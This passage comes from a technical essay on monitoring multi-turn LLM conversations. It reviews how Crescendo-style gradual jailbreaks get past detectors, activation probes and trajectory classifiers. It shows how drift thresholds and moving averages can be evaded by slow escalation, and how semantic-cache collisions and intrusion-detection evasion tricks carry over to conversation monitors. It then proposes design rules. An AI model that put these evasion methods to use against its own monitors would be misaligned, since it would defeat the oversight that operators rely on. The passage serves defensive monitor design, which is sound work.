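Crescendo's messages look harmless partly because they leave the goal out. Russinovich and colleagues showed this with a mild goal, getting Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They used three messages, the last of which referred to the word only with a pronoun, and the model was 99.9% likely to comply. When the last message identified the word instead, with everything before it unchanged, the probability fell below 1%. When they kept the pronoun but dropped the opening message, the probability was 17.3%.

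These probabilities are estimates based on how the reply began, from a single example on a model from 2023, so the exact numbers matter less than the size of the drops. Attackers have a strong reason to keep incriminating words out of their own messages, and when they do, a change test that compares only user messages has little to measure.

The assistant's own earlier text accounts for much of its compliance. In the same example, the researchers gave the model its previous reply one sentence at a time, and the probability of compliance rose as the text grew. When they deleted the most influential sentence, the probability still rose to 100%. A monitor therefore can't count on finding one sentence that marks the turning point.

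*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* directly measures how ordinary the user's messages look. It tests a detector called GradSafe on the 149 successful Crescendo attacks and on 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. GradSafe works out how a model's parameters would have to change for the model to comply with a message, then compares that change with the one for known harmful requests.

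The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. GradSafe scored 0.50 when it read one user message at a time. When it read three together, it scored 0.31, so ordinary conversations usually scored higher than attacks. Llama Guard 3 did worse, with 0.14 on single messages.

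This is partly because real users on WildChat write emotionally, ask about sensitive subjects and sometimes attempt jailbreaks themselves, while the automated attacker asks neutral, formal questions. Attacks written by people seem easier to detect. GradSafe reached 0.81 on 537 of them, reading one message at a time.

Neither detector received the assistant's replies, although Llama Guard is designed to read them. Harmful material usually first appears in the replies, so a change test that ignores them may miss it. In the original manual tests, an output filter on Google's Gemini service reacted to two of the ten tasks after the model had complied.

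### What the assistant's activations show

An operator with access to the assistant's activations could instead build a change test on them. Whether this works seems to depend on how the operator trains the test.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) attacked a version of Llama 3 8B protected by "circuit breakers", extra training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. In earlier tests by the inventors of circuit breakers, unfamiliar single-message attacks succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. In the 2025 study, automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time, not much below the 64.2% against the unprotected model.

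To find out why, the researchers trained small classifiers to distinguish harmful from harmless text using the model's activations. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on single exchanges they hadn't seen in training. For each of five successful Crescendo attacks, the researchers then fed the model the same final reply with varying amounts of the preceding conversation. As they included more turns, the classifiers tended to label fewer of the reply's tokens harmful, with the sharpest drop usually at the first added turn. A monitor that relied on such a classifier could rate replies as increasingly safe as an attack went on.

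Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, found the opposite trend. They ran Crescendo and two other attacks on three small open models, using harmful goals and harmless goals on matching topics. They averaged the activations for each group and used the difference between the two averages as a scale of harmfulness. Harmful and harmless conversations were hard to separate on this scale at early turns and easier later. Separation was best when the model received the whole conversation and generally worse when it received only the latest message.

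Both results can be right because the teams measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues applied classifiers trained on single exchanges to the tokens of the reply. Husieva and Alvarez examined the end of the user's message, and their best scale came from the final turns of multi-turn conversations. Together, the studies suggest that the activations contain evidence of harm that a probe trained only on single exchanges may miss.

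Training on multi-turn attacks would be only a partial fix, because even the better scale was weak at early turns, and a scale learned from one attack worked less well on the others. Bullwinkel and colleagues analysed only five attacks in depth, and neither team tested its measurements as a working monitor.

### Whether the shape of a conversation gives an attack away

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, are more optimistic about detecting attacks in early turns. They argue that an attacker who steers a conversation towards a forbidden goal leaves a recognisable path, which a monitor could detect before any harmful text appears. The Indian Institute of Management Bangalore also issued the same study as working paper 742.

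Ozmen and Majumdar generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four open models, about 70% of which succeeded. They turned each message into a vector and treated each conversation as a path from one vector to the next. For each path, they calculated features such as its total length, the distance between its ends, how directly it ran and how much its pace varied. They trained simple classifiers on these features to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, and reached an AUROC of 0.991.

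Ozmen and Majumdar also showed that this figure is mostly an artefact of conversation length. Every failed attack ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average, so a classifier could do well just by picking out the short conversations. They estimate that length accounts for about 95% of the separation.

To remove this effect, they kept only the conversations with at least six turns and cut each to its first six. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns of the same conversations, it was 0.61, while Llama Guard 4 scored 0.49. The early turns therefore predict the outcome, though weakly. At the default threshold, about 70% of the attacks that the six-turn classifiers flagged as successful had failed.

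The length-corrected results describe unusually slow successes, since only about 640 of roughly 5,240 successful attacks lasted six turns. They don't show how well the method would work on a typical attack that ends in three turns.

A bigger problem for a monitor is that both groups consisted of attacks. Without ordinary conversations, the experiment can't show whether an attacker's path differs from that of a student, a novelist or someone restoring a boat. It also treats failed attacks as conversations a monitor shouldn't flag, but an operator would want to know about those too.

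The detector from Hu and colleagues is stronger evidence that the course of a conversation can reveal an attack, because its test set included harmless conversations. Some of these were designed to resemble attacks, for example by growing steadily more complex, but the detector still caught most jailbreaks with few false alarms.

Hu and colleagues also tested a version that compared summaries of the messages but couldn't look up the details. It caught almost as many jailbreaks, but false alarms rose from 2.8% to 5.1% of safe conversations, which they attribute to harmless instructional conversations. A person learning a skill also moves from general questions to specific ones, so a monitor needs the content of the messages as well as their progression to tell learners from attackers. The detector judged each conversation up to the last user message, so these results don't show how early it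 could have detected a jailbreak.

The choice of harmless conversations can change such results substantially. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, GradSafe, reading three messages at a time, scored 0.98 when the harmless conversations were short, tidy ones written by a language model. The score fell to 0.76 with real WildChat conversations matched to the attacks in length. The same threshold flagged 8.7% of the model-written harmless conversations and 90.9% of the real ones.

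None of these detectors was tested against an attacker who knew how it worked and tried to evade it. The path signal would probably be easy to weaken, because the attacker writes half the messages and sets the pace. Harmless detours would make the path longer and less direct. Some attacks already adjust their steps according to the assistant's replies. Chain of Attack, described by Zhang, Wei and colleagues, measures how close each reply is to the goal and retries if the conversation isn't getting closer. Foot-in-the-Door can insert an intermediate step when the assistant refuses. An adaptive attacker could use similar measurements to keep every step below a change test's threshold.

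Zhang, Wei and colleagues also tested a guardrail that models how a dialogue develops and tries to block unsafe transitions. Their strongest attack, which combines parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming, succeeded against Llama 3 70B 84.1% of the time with the guardrail and 88.7% of the time in the main tests without it. The attack wasn't designed to evade that guardrail, so the result is discouraging for defences that track how a dialogue develops.

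The content of the replies is harder for an attacker to control because the harmful material has to appear in them in some form. The attacker can have the assistant disguise it, or split the goal into separate questions that each get a harmless answer. But disguising the material makes the assistant less accurate, and splitting the goal leaves the attacker to assemble the answers.

### Signals that a monitor could measure

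The entries below on topic, specificity and reliance on earlier replies are mostly inferred from how the attacks work, because the studies didn't track these signals separately from turn to turn.

| Signal | In ordinary conversations | During gradual escalation | How an attacker can hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Drifts, and may jump suddenly | Starts near the subject of the goal and narrows towards it | Take smaller steps or add harmless detours |
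| Specificity | Often rises when someone is learning or solving a problem | Rises from background to details that someone could use to cause harm | Little need to hide it, because harmless teaching looks similar |
| Reliance on earlier replies | Common, as in "make it shorter" | Tends to grow, until the final request may mean little without the replies | Difficult to avoid, because naming the goal makes a refusal more likely |
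| Refusals and retries | Occasional, and users often move on | The user rewords a refused request, or refusals become rarer as context builds up | Remove refused turns from the history or open a new conversation |
| Content of the assistant's replies | Usually harmless throughout | Harmful material often appears here before it appears in any user message | Have the assistant disguise it, or split the goal into harmless-looking questions |
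| Assistant's activations | Can look like those in an attack's early turns | Harm may become easier to detect at the user's later messages, while the reply itself looks more harmless | Use a kind of attack that was missing from the probe's training |
| Number of turns | Varies widely | About three in many automated successes, possibly dozens with a patient attacker | Choose a length that is common among ordinary users |

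## Setting the test for whether anything has changed

A change test comes down to one comparison. Let *s* be the current state of the conversation, usually a vector computed from its text, and let *r* be the reference point. The monitor skips the full analysis if

*d*(*s*, *r*) < δ

where *d* is a measure of distance and δ (delta) is a threshold. Once the distance reaches δ, the full analysis runs. The designer has to choose *r*, *d* and δ, and a poor choice of *r* can make the other two irrelevant.

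### What to compare the conversation with

Suppose δ is 0.15 and the boat conversation moves by 0.10 per turn, always in the same direction. If the monitor compares each turn with the previous one, it measures 0.10 every time and never runs a full analysis. After ten turns the conversation has moved 1.0, almost seven times the threshold, and still has its original verdict.

Now suppose the monitor compares each turn with the state at the last full analysis. The distance is 0.10 after one turn and 0.20 after two, so the test triggers on the second turn. The state at that turn becomes the new reference point, so the test triggers every two turns and the monitor runs five full analyses in ten turns. An attacker can take smaller steps, but on a skipped turn the measured state is always within 0.15 of the last state the monitor fully analyzed.

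A small programming mistake can remove this protection. If the software saves the current state as the reference point on every turn, including skipped ones, it again compares each turn only with the one before it. An auditor should check that the code that writes the reference point runs only after a full analysis has finished.

The opening of the conversation is another possible reference point, and it can't shift gradually as the conversation goes on. But people change topics, and once the boat owner has moved 0.15 away from the opening question, the test triggers on nearly every later turn and the monitor saves almost no computation.

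Some designers will prefer a moving average, because a single odd message doesn't disturb it much. On each turn the monitor measures the distance to the average, then updates the average by giving weight α to the newest turn and 1 − α to the old value. Call the gap before an update *g*. The update shrinks it to (1 − α)*g*, and the next turn adds the drift per turn, *v*. The gap settles where these balance:

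*g* = (1 − α)*g* + *v*, so *g* = *v*/α

With *v* = 0.02 and α = 0.2, the gap settles at 0.10, below the threshold of 0.15, so the test never triggers even though the conversation moves 1.0 in 50 turns. In general, the test misses any steady drift of up to αδ per turn, which is 0.03 here. A smaller α lowers that limit, and at α = 0 the average is a fixed reference point.

### Fast and slow averages

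A more refined test keeps two averages, one that follows the conversation quickly and one that follows it slowly, and triggers when they move apart. *HoloAegis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 496 conversations, using vectors from a small text encoder. The paired averages separated attacks from harmless conversations with an AUROC of 0.730, compared with 0.684 for a single average and 0.656 for the last turn alone. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the researchers call the result promising rather than decisive.

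The pair of averages still misses drift that is slow enough. Under a steady drift of *v* per turn, the gap between the averages settles at *v*(1/α_slow − 1/α_fast). With illustrative weights of 0.1 (slow) and 0.5 (fast), the gap is 8*v*, so steady drift below about 0.019 per turn never triggers a threshold of 0.15.

The table compares the options with δ = 0.15, assuming that every reference starts at the state the last full analysis read.

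| Reference point | Steps of 0.10 | Steps of 0.02 | Steady drift that never triggers the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous turn | Never triggers | Never triggers | Anything below 0.15 per turn |
| Moving average, α = 0.2 | Triggers on turn 2 | Never triggers | Up to 0.03 per turn |
| Fast and slow averages, α = 0.5 and 0.1 | Triggers on turn 3 | Triggers on turn 28 | Below about 0.019 per turn |
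| Last full analysis | Triggers on turn 2 | Triggers on turn 8 | None |

These figures assume that distances along a straight path add up. Cosine distance, the usual choice for text vectors, makes gradual movement even harder to detect between neighbouring turns. It equals 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so for small angles it grows roughly with the square of the angle. Ten steps of 0.01 in the same direction therefore add up to about 0.85, not 0.10. A monitor with a threshold of 0.15 would miss this movement if it compared only neighbouring turns, but would detect it on the fourth step if it compared each turn with the last full analysis.

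### The boiling frog

Network security researchers found the same weakness in the 2000s and named it after the story of the frog that stays in slowly heated water. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector that learns normal network traffic patterns from recent data and flags departures from them. An attacker who plans to flood the network can first add junk traffic so that the detector learns to treat large swings as normal.

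On data from Abilene, a backbone network, the detector normally missed 4% of floods. An attacker who added junk traffic for one week, increasing the affected traffic by an average of 10%, raised that to 24%. When the attacker instead increased the junk traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, they had a 50% chance of going unnoticed.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) went on to develop a defence, *Antidote*, that learns normal traffic using robust statistics, which extreme values distort less. It would help a conversation monitor less, because robust statistics rely on most of the data being free of the attacker's influence, and in an escalating conversation the attacker has written or prompted most of the recent text.

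*The Frog-Boiling Attack*, by Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, describes the closest parallel to a change test. They attacked a system that gives each computer a position on a map, where the distance between two computers predicts how long a message takes to travel between them. Computers report their own positions, and a filter discards reports that differ too much from earlier ones. The attackers reported positions that were only slightly wrong, waited for the other computers to accept them, and then reported positions that were a little further off.

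With no attackers, the median error of the map's predictions was 0.11. With 5% of computers attacking, it rose to 0.28 after two hours and 0.57 after 14. Random false reports did less damage, peaking at 0.22, even with no filter and twice as many attackers. The filter failed because it added every report it accepted to the history it used to judge the next one. A moving average that absorbs skipped turns has the same flaw.

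*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), by contrast, tested neural-network detectors for industrial control systems and found them harder to poison gradually. This may be partly because the detector was retrained on its old data along with the new, so the early data kept its influence. Either way, a monitor can keep a reference point that only a full analysis can change, instead of learning what is normal from the person it is monitoring.

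### What a fixed reference point doesn't bound

A fixed reference point limits only the movement that *d* measures. Most text vectors mainly capture subject matter, and a conversation can become dangerous without changing subject. The boat owner might stay on the subject of varnish remover while asking what it contains, then which ingredient is most flammable, then how much vapour a closed garage can hold before it ignites.

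Mishra and colleagues tested a drift signal that measures cosine distance from a fixed anchor, the purpose the user stated at the start. They used generated eight-turn conversations in which each harmful group had a harmless counterpart on matching topics. The largest drift in a conversation separated harmful from harmless conversations with an AUROC of 0.553, barely better than guessing. A language model that read the whole transcript separated them perfectly, so the text contained evidence that the distance did not capture.

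The average combines very different scores for different attacks. Drift scored 0.992 at detecting requests split into fragments, but 0.000 on attacks that collect personal details one at a time. The harmless conversations in that group were about historical figures such as Marie Curie, and every one drifted further than every harmful conversation. On a later version of the benchmark, drift scored 0.653 against attackers who set up a fictional role and stayed in it. These conversations come from templates, so the exact scores may reflect the templates as much as the attackers. But drift also scored only 0.616 on attacks written by people.

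Text vectors can also miss the detail that makes an ordinary request harmful, even when they are very good at recognising familiar kinds of harm. *HoloAegis* classifies a prompt by how close its vector is to those of known safe and unsafe examples. It scored 0.625 on XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that use similar words, while WildGuard, a language model trained as a guardrail, scored 0.982. On HarmBench, where the harmful requests form a tight cluster, *HoloAegis* scored 0.987 and WildGuard 0.789.

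Li, Liu and colleagues also tried sending only the uncertain cases to WildGuard. That raised the XSTest score to 0.94, but 96% of the prompts had to go to WildGuard, which left almost no saving.

The choice of *s* also matters, because an average over every turn so far gives each new turn less weight as the conversation grows. Suppose the full analysis last ran at turn 49, and every later turn lies at distance 1 from everything before it. After *k* such turns the average has moved *k*/(49 + *k*), so the test with δ = 0.15 triggers only on the ninth. The monitor should therefore compute a separate vector for the turns since the last full analysis instead of averaging them with the whole history.

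### When similar text gets the same answer

Semantic caches provide more evidence on treating similar text as equivalent. They return a stored answer when the distance between a new question and an old one falls below a threshold, which is the same rule a monitor would use to reuse an old verdict. Their error rates don't carry over to a monitor, because they store answers rather than safety verdicts.

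*Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shah, 2026) tested a simple semantic cache in front of a system that looks up documents before answering. In five of the six test conditions, the cache gave wrong stored answers to 26.0–51.5% of all questions from multi-turn conversations.

The 26.0% figure comes from a condition that repeated earlier questions word for word, so many of the answers were probably already wrong when the cache stored them. The sixth condition used questions that resembled earlier ones but depended on different documents. The cache answered 67% of these from storage with no recorded errors, which is hard to believe and suggests that the scoring missed some.

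Shah's second dataset, of single questions that need several documents, shows the effect of changed documents more clearly. When the test repeated questions without changing the documents, 37% of the reused answers were wrong, compared with 56% when it first changed numbers in the documents. The questions looked the same in both conditions, so the difference roughly measures the harm from ignoring changes in the documents.

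Shah's remedy reuses an answer only if four checks pass:

1. The new question is similar to the old one.
2. A fresh search finds mostly the same passages.
3. The versions of those passages match.
4. The passages contain most of the stored answer's significant words.

On the multi-turn questions with altered documents, this cut the share of all questions that got a wrong stored answer from 51.5% to 1.5%, mainly by answering only 2% from storage. Across all six multi-turn conditions, the typical response was 1.07 times as fast as with no cache, compared with 1.73 times for the simple cache. Shah concludes that a cache should mostly be off for conversations whose focus keeps shifting.

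The fourth check provided nearly all the protection. Removing it roughly tripled the rate of wrong stored answers, while removing either the second or the third made almost no difference. This is awkward for a monitor because the fourth check compares the stored result with the new evidence, and a change test is meant to spare the monitor from reading that evidence closely.

### When an attacker makes the texts match

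Some matches are accidental, but attackers can also create them deliberately. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote text whose vectors matched those of other users' unrelated questions, so the cache gave those users the attacker's answer. The matches succeeded 86% of the time. The attackers could not see the target's vector model, so they practised on a public one. Keeping a monitor's vector model secret is therefore weak protection.

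The researchers explain why a better vector model won't remove the weakness. A cryptographic hash resists deliberate matches because changing one character scrambles the whole output. In a semantic cache, small changes in wording must leave the key almost unchanged so that the cache can match similar text. That tolerance also makes it easier for an attacker to produce a match deliberately.

They also prove a bound. If the cache reuses a result for a share *h* of queries, and reuse would be correct for a share *p*, then the share of reused results that are wrong is at least 1 − *p*/*h*. The same bound applies to skipped turns. In a ten-turn attack where the stored "safe" verdict is right for the first three turns and wrong afterwards, a monitor that skips eight turns has the wrong verdict on at least 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 62.5% of them, or five of the eight. In harmless conversations *p* is close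 to 1, so the bound allows almost any amount of skipping without wrong verdicts. A high skip rate on ordinary traffic therefore doesn't show how the test would perform during an attack.

Attacking a monitor is probably easier than attacking a shared cache, because the attacker only has to stay close to a conversation they have been writing from the start. Someone attacking a shared cache has to match a stranger's question with text about something else.

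The reply is harder for an attacker to control than the question, and *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its defence on this. When a new question matches a stored one, the system generates the first 20 tokens of a fresh reply and reuses the stored reply only if its opening matches them. Across two language models, two vector models and two kinds of attack, this cut the share of attacks that produced a match from 79–95% to 0–4%. The system still reused stored replies for 85–93% of harmless rewordings, down from 95–100%. Attacks optimised against the defence got past it in 4 of 200 attempts with one method and in none with the other.

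Liang and colleagues' defence checks only the opening of a reply, because generating the rest would waste the saving from the cache. When the attacker arranged for a normal answer first and the harmful material after it, 17% of attempts succeeded. A monitor usually has the finished reply, so its change test can compare the whole text.

Checking the reply only in doubtful cases doesn't work either. When Liang and colleagues limited the reply check to questions that barely matched, they still had to check nearly all the malicious matches to get similar protection.

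Their argument for the defence assumes that a malicious reply differs clearly from the genuine one. Gradual escalation breaks that assumption if the monitor compares each reply with the previous one, since each goes only slightly further. The monitor therefore has to compare replies, like the user's messages, with the last full analysis.

### Choosing the threshold

A threshold could guarantee that the monitor never skips an analysis that would have raised the alarm, provided the risk score from the full analysis can rise by at most *L* for each unit of distance. If the last score was 0.2 and the alarm sounds at 0.8, the monitor can safely skip until the conversation has moved (0.8 − 0.2)/*L*, which is 0.3 when *L* = 2.

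Nobody has a useful value of *L* for text, because a tiny edit can reverse the right verdict, as in the garage example from *DailySafe*. The formula still supports shrinking δ when the last full analysis scored close to the alarm threshold, because a score of 0.75 can rise much less than a score of 0.05 before it triggers the alarm.

Without a guarantee, choosing δ means trading computation against missed attacks. On the topic-matched benchmark from Mishra and colleagues, a drift threshold set to flag 90% of harmful conversations also flagged 66.7% of the harmless ones. The figure was 64.4% on the attacks written by people. Those rates would make drift unusable as an alarm, but they are more tolerable in a change test, where a false trigger only causes one full analysis and doesn't interrupt the user. Still, an operator can't skip 95% of turns using drift alone without missing many attacks.

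A threshold that works on one set of attacks may fail on another. Mishra and colleagues also trained a small neural network to score conversations from several signals, and chose a threshold that caught 90% of generated attacks. The same threshold caught only 20.7% of attacks written by people. The network still ranked most of these attacks above harmless chats, with an AUROC of 0.919, so the low detection rate was mainly due to the threshold.

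The designer should therefore choose δ using attacks from more than one source. The designer can run the full analysis on every turn of recorded attacks, note the turn at which the verdict changes, and set δ so that the test would have triggered by that turn in, say, 95% of the attacks. The designer should check how many turns the test skips in ordinary conversations only after setting δ.

This calculation should include the time the test itself takes. A change test that is nearly as slow as a small classifier has little purpose, because the operator could run the classifier on every turn instead. In one set of timings by Mishra and colleagues, computing their three signals took 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation, while a small version of Llama Guard 3 read the whole transcript in 84 milliseconds. By 32 turns, the signals took 407 milliseconds per turn, because the software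 recalculated them over the growing history. *HoloAegis* needs about 11 milliseconds for a single text, most of it to compute the vector.

### Rules for the test

The test should compare the current state with the state at the last completed full analysis, and only another completed full analysis should be able to replace that reference point. Drift below the threshold δ can still contain evidence, which a cumulative score can add up across turns.

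The test should measure several different kinds of signal, always including the content of the replies, because each kind misses some changes. Liang and colleagues found that vector models tend to make related mistakes, so running several of them side by side helps less than it seems to.

The monitor should skip the full analysis only if every signal is below its own threshold. If the signals are averaged, several low ones can offset a high one. When Mishra and colleagues combined their three signals in a weighted average, the standard weights gave an AUROC of 0.523 across five kinds of attack. The best weights they found reached 0.784, but they put 95% of the weight on the refusal trend, which is close to using that signal alone. Separate thresholds require more computation. If four signals each trigger independently on 5% of ordinary turns, the monitor runs a full analysis on 1 − 0.95⁴,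 or about 19%, of them.

Some events should force a full analysis whatever the distances are. Shah's version check is a good model because it detects any change to a source, however small. Comparing version numbers or hashes is an exact test for such changes and takes almost no compute.

| Event | Why a distance can miss it | What the monitor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits, deletes or reorders earlier turns | The newest message may look the same as before | Hashes of the earlier turns, in order, against the monitor's own copy |
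| The user adds a file or image | The message that comes with it may be ordinary | Whether an attachment is new, and a hash of its contents |
| A tool or search returns new material | The user wrote none of it | A hash of each result and the version of its source |
| The operator changes the policy, alarm threshold or classifier | The conversation is unchanged, so every distance is zero | Version numbers stored with the verdict |
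| The test cannot read part of a turn | A vector model may cut off long text or handle a language badly | Length, language and format limits |

The monitor should also run the full analysis if the test times out or returns an error. Otherwise, an attacker who can crash the test could switch off the monitor.

On each turn, the monitor can apply the rules in this order:

1. Compare hashes and version numbers. If one of the listed events has occurred, run the full analysis.
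2. Measure each signal's distance from its value at the last full analysis. If any distance reaches its threshold, run the full analysis.
3. Otherwise, skip the turn and leave every reference value as it was.
4. After a completed full analysis, store the new verdict, reference values, hashes and version numbers together.

If every tool result forces a full analysis, the monitor may have few turns to skip when an AI agent calls a tool on almost every turn. It is better to reduce the compute each analysis needs than to exempt tool results, because a web page or document can carry an attacker's instructions. With key-value caching, a forced analysis at turn 50 mostly has to process the new material. The monitor can also ignore a result whose hash matches one it has already analysed in the same place in the conversation.

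Even with these rules, an attacker can look for a harmful change that no signal measures and no listed event covers. The change test can't detect such a change, so the monitor also needs to run full analyses on a schedule, regardless of the test's result.

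## Lessons from intrusion detection on stored state and skipped traffic

Network intrusion detection systems search traffic for signs of a break-in. They have stored state and skipped traffic since the 1990s, so attackers have had decades to look for weaknesses in them. They share several problems with the boat monitor, and researchers have documented how they fail in much more detail.

### How a detector rebuilds a connection

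A computer splits a request to a website into packets, which can arrive late, twice or out of order. Under TCP, a protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, each packet has a sequence number that marks its place in the stream. In a process called reassembly, the receiving computer uses these numbers to put the packets in order, discards duplicates and waits for the sender to resend anything missing.

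An intrusion detection system usually sits outside the traffic's path and copies packets as they pass. An attack can span several packets, so the detector has to reassemble each connection itself before it searches for known attack patterns. For each connection, it stores the two addresses, the next sequence number it expects and any text it hasn't finished checking. *Inspection of raw stream data*, part of the manual for the open-source detector Suricata, illustrates how much the packets can vary. Even if 100 bytes arrive in order, the sender can divide them into packets in 2⁹⁹ ways.

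The detector is at a disadvantage because it can't get a missed packet resent and has to predict which packets the receiver will accept.

### When the detector and the receiver have different text

*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) showed how attackers can exploit a detector's wrong predictions about which packets the receiver will accept. Suppose a detector searches for the word "varnish". In an insertion attack, the attacker adds a packet that the detector accepts and the receiver discards, such as one that fails an error check the detector doesn't perform. The detector's copy becomes "varxnish", which doesn't match, while the receiver gets "varnish". In an evasion attack, the receiver accepts a packet that the detector discards, so the detector's copy might become "varish".

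Making the detector stricter prevents some insertions but allows more evasions. To prevent both, the detector has to accept exactly what the receiver accepts, but receivers differ. For example, when two packets had different text for the same place in the stream, Windows NT 4.0 always kept the text that arrived first, while several Unix systems sometimes kept the later text.

Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular intrusion detection products with a well-known attack on web servers. All four missed the attack when its packets arrived in fragments, which the receiving computer could put back together.

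Detectors still have this weakness. *Overlapping data in network protocols* (2025) found that neither Suricata nor Zeek, another open-source detector, fully matches any of the tested operating systems in how it handles overlapping IP packets. According to *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025), Suricata and a third detector, Snort, matched current versions of Windows, Debian and OpenBSD whenever two pieces of TCP data overlapped. When three pieces overlapped, only Snort and Windows still matched in every case. Auditors of conversation monitors should therefore test combinations of edits as well as single edits.

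A conversation monitor has the same weakness if its stored history differs from the text the assistant receives. Most language models keep nothing between requests, so the application resends the history each time and can change it.

| What happens | Text that only the monitor has | Text that only the assistant has |
|---|---|---|
| The user edits an earlier message | The old wording | The new wording |
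| The user regenerates a reply | The rejected reply | The replacement, if the monitor didn't record it |
| The user or the application removes a turn | The removed turn | None |
| Software shortens a long history | The oldest turns | Any summary that replaces them |
| The application adds instructions or documents | None | The added material |

Text that only the assistant has is more dangerous than text that only the monitor has, because harmful material can enter the conversation unchecked, as in an evasion attack. Text that only the monitor has works like an insertion attack, because surrounding harmless turns that no longer affect the assistant can make a suspicious conversation look milder.

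A mismatch can also arise without the operator's knowledge. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) describes how gateways, companies that pass requests on to language models, can silently drop part of the history or cut off a reply. It tests for this with a 25-turn conversation that begins by giving the model an identity and a user preference. An operator can run a similar test by stating a preference at turn 1 and asking about it at turn 25.

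Human reviewers can be misled too. RealSecure, one of the products that Ptacek and Newsham tested, checked packets less carefully when it replayed a session for an administrator than when it searched for attacks, so the administrator could see a different stream from the one the detector had analysed. Similarly, a reviewer who reads the transcript from the chat window may not see what the model received.

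### Tying a verdict to the exact text

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, reviewed several ways to remove the ambiguity. A detector could follow every possible reading of a stream, but the number of readings grows too quickly. In one example, eight packets offer two letters for each of four positions, which makes 16 possible words. They instead developed a normalizer, a device that rewrites ambiguous packets before they reach the detector or the receiver. Another option, from a post in the *IDS mailing list archives*, is for the receiving computer to work with the detector in real time.

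That last option is much easier for an operator who assembles the assistant's requests than for someone protecting a large network. The operator can give the monitor the exact text that goes to the model and tie each verdict to a hash of it:

1. Just before calling the model, the software lists everything in the request in order, including instructions, messages, replies, tool results and images.
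2. It hashes the first item, then hashes that result together with the second item, and so on. The final hash depends on every item and on their order.
3. The monitor stores the final hash with its verdict, along with the number of items it covers.
4. On the next turn, the software recomputes the hash over the same number of items. If it matches, the conversation has only grown, and the monitor can go on to the change test. If it doesn't match, the monitor runs a full analysis.

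The software has to compute the hash after the last step that can alter the request. If another company's gateway handles the request afterward, the hash can't cover any changes that gateway makes.

A mismatch is a reason to run a full analysis, but it is weak evidence of an attack, since ordinary users also edit messages and regenerate replies. Handley and colleagues describe the same difficulty in networks, where harmless traffic is often strange enough to look like attempted evasion.

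Once a conversation outgrows the model's context limit, the application needs to drop old turns in batches. If it drops only the oldest turn each time, the start of the request changes on every turn and the hash never matches. Dropping 20 turns at once limits mismatches to about one in 20 turns and also lets the classifier reuse more of its key-value cache.

The exact context shows what can influence the next reply, but not everything the user has learned. Someone who regenerates a reply four times has read five versions, and the assistant's context contains only one. The monitor therefore also needs a permanent log of everything the user and the assistant have written, including the refused turns that a Crescendo attacker removes before trying again.

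### Deciding early that the rest is uninteresting

Some detectors stop reading a connection once they have checked its opening. *Shunting* (González, Paxson and Weaver, 2007) describes a system based on the observation that much traffic is "likely uninteresting" after some initial analysis. The system pairs an inexpensive hardware device with a detector that runs on an ordinary computer. The device looks up each packet in its tables and forwards it, drops it or, by default, diverts it through the detector. When the detector has read enough of a connection, it can change the table entry to "forward", and the remaining packets pass without analysis.

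Paxson (2010), in *Detecting and Blocking Network Attacks at Ultra High Speeds*, gives two reasons to expect this to work. A few large connections carry nearly all the data, and the start of a large connection usually contains most of what matters for security, such as the login, the file type and the choice of encryption. With SSH, a protocol for remote logins, the detector stops reading once encryption begins, which loses little because it couldn't read the encrypted part anyway. Paxson also describes a bank where skipping is unsafe because regulations require it to examine all its web traffic.

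Zeek's developers are still working on shunting. *Addressing the Elephant in the Traffic* (Typanski and Grashöfer, 2026) discusses skipping encrypted connections and those larger than 1 MB. In laboratory tests with about 88% encrypted traffic, shunting let Zeek handle 7–38% more traffic without losing packets, depending on the configuration.

Ending a skip proved harder than starting one. Zeek receives no more data from a skipped connection, so nothing the attacker sends can make it resume inspection. Typanski and Grashöfer considered still forwarding the control packets that help Zeek detect the end of a connection, but some of these also carry data, and for SSH almost nothing would then be skipped. They used timeouts instead. In the version they presented, if a Zeek process crashes, it loses track of the connections it was skipping, and those connections stay skipped.

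Suricata offers a similar shortcut. Suricata's *Bypass Keyword* describes a rule option that excludes large flows, such as Netflix videos, from further evaluation. Suricata doesn't allow this option in firewall mode, because traffic could then bypass the firewall. Another setting skips the rest of a connection once Suricata has reassembled a fixed amount, about a million bytes in the manual's example. In *Stream bypass documentation note*, a question on Suricata's forum, Jeff quotes the configuration file's warning that this "can lead to missing important traffic".

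Skipping the rest of a conversation once it is marked "safe" is the same kind of shortcut, but harder to justify. The type of a file can be identified near the start of its transfer, but in gradual escalation the harmful material comes last. Zeek also misses little by skipping encrypted data, which it can't read, whereas a monitor can usually read the whole conversation.

The monitor should therefore never exempt more than one turn at a time, and should run the change test on every turn. New text can then end the skipping, which new traffic can't do in Zeek. Permission to skip should expire after a set number of turns, and the monitor should run the full analysis whenever permission is missing, so that a crash causes extra work instead of a permanent gap in monitoring.

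The monitor should also record what it skips. Zeek's shunting package counts the packets and bytes in each skipped connection and notes when the last packet arrived. A conversation monitor can store the length and time of each skipped turn so that an auditor can calculate how much text was not fully analyzed.

### State that expires or runs out

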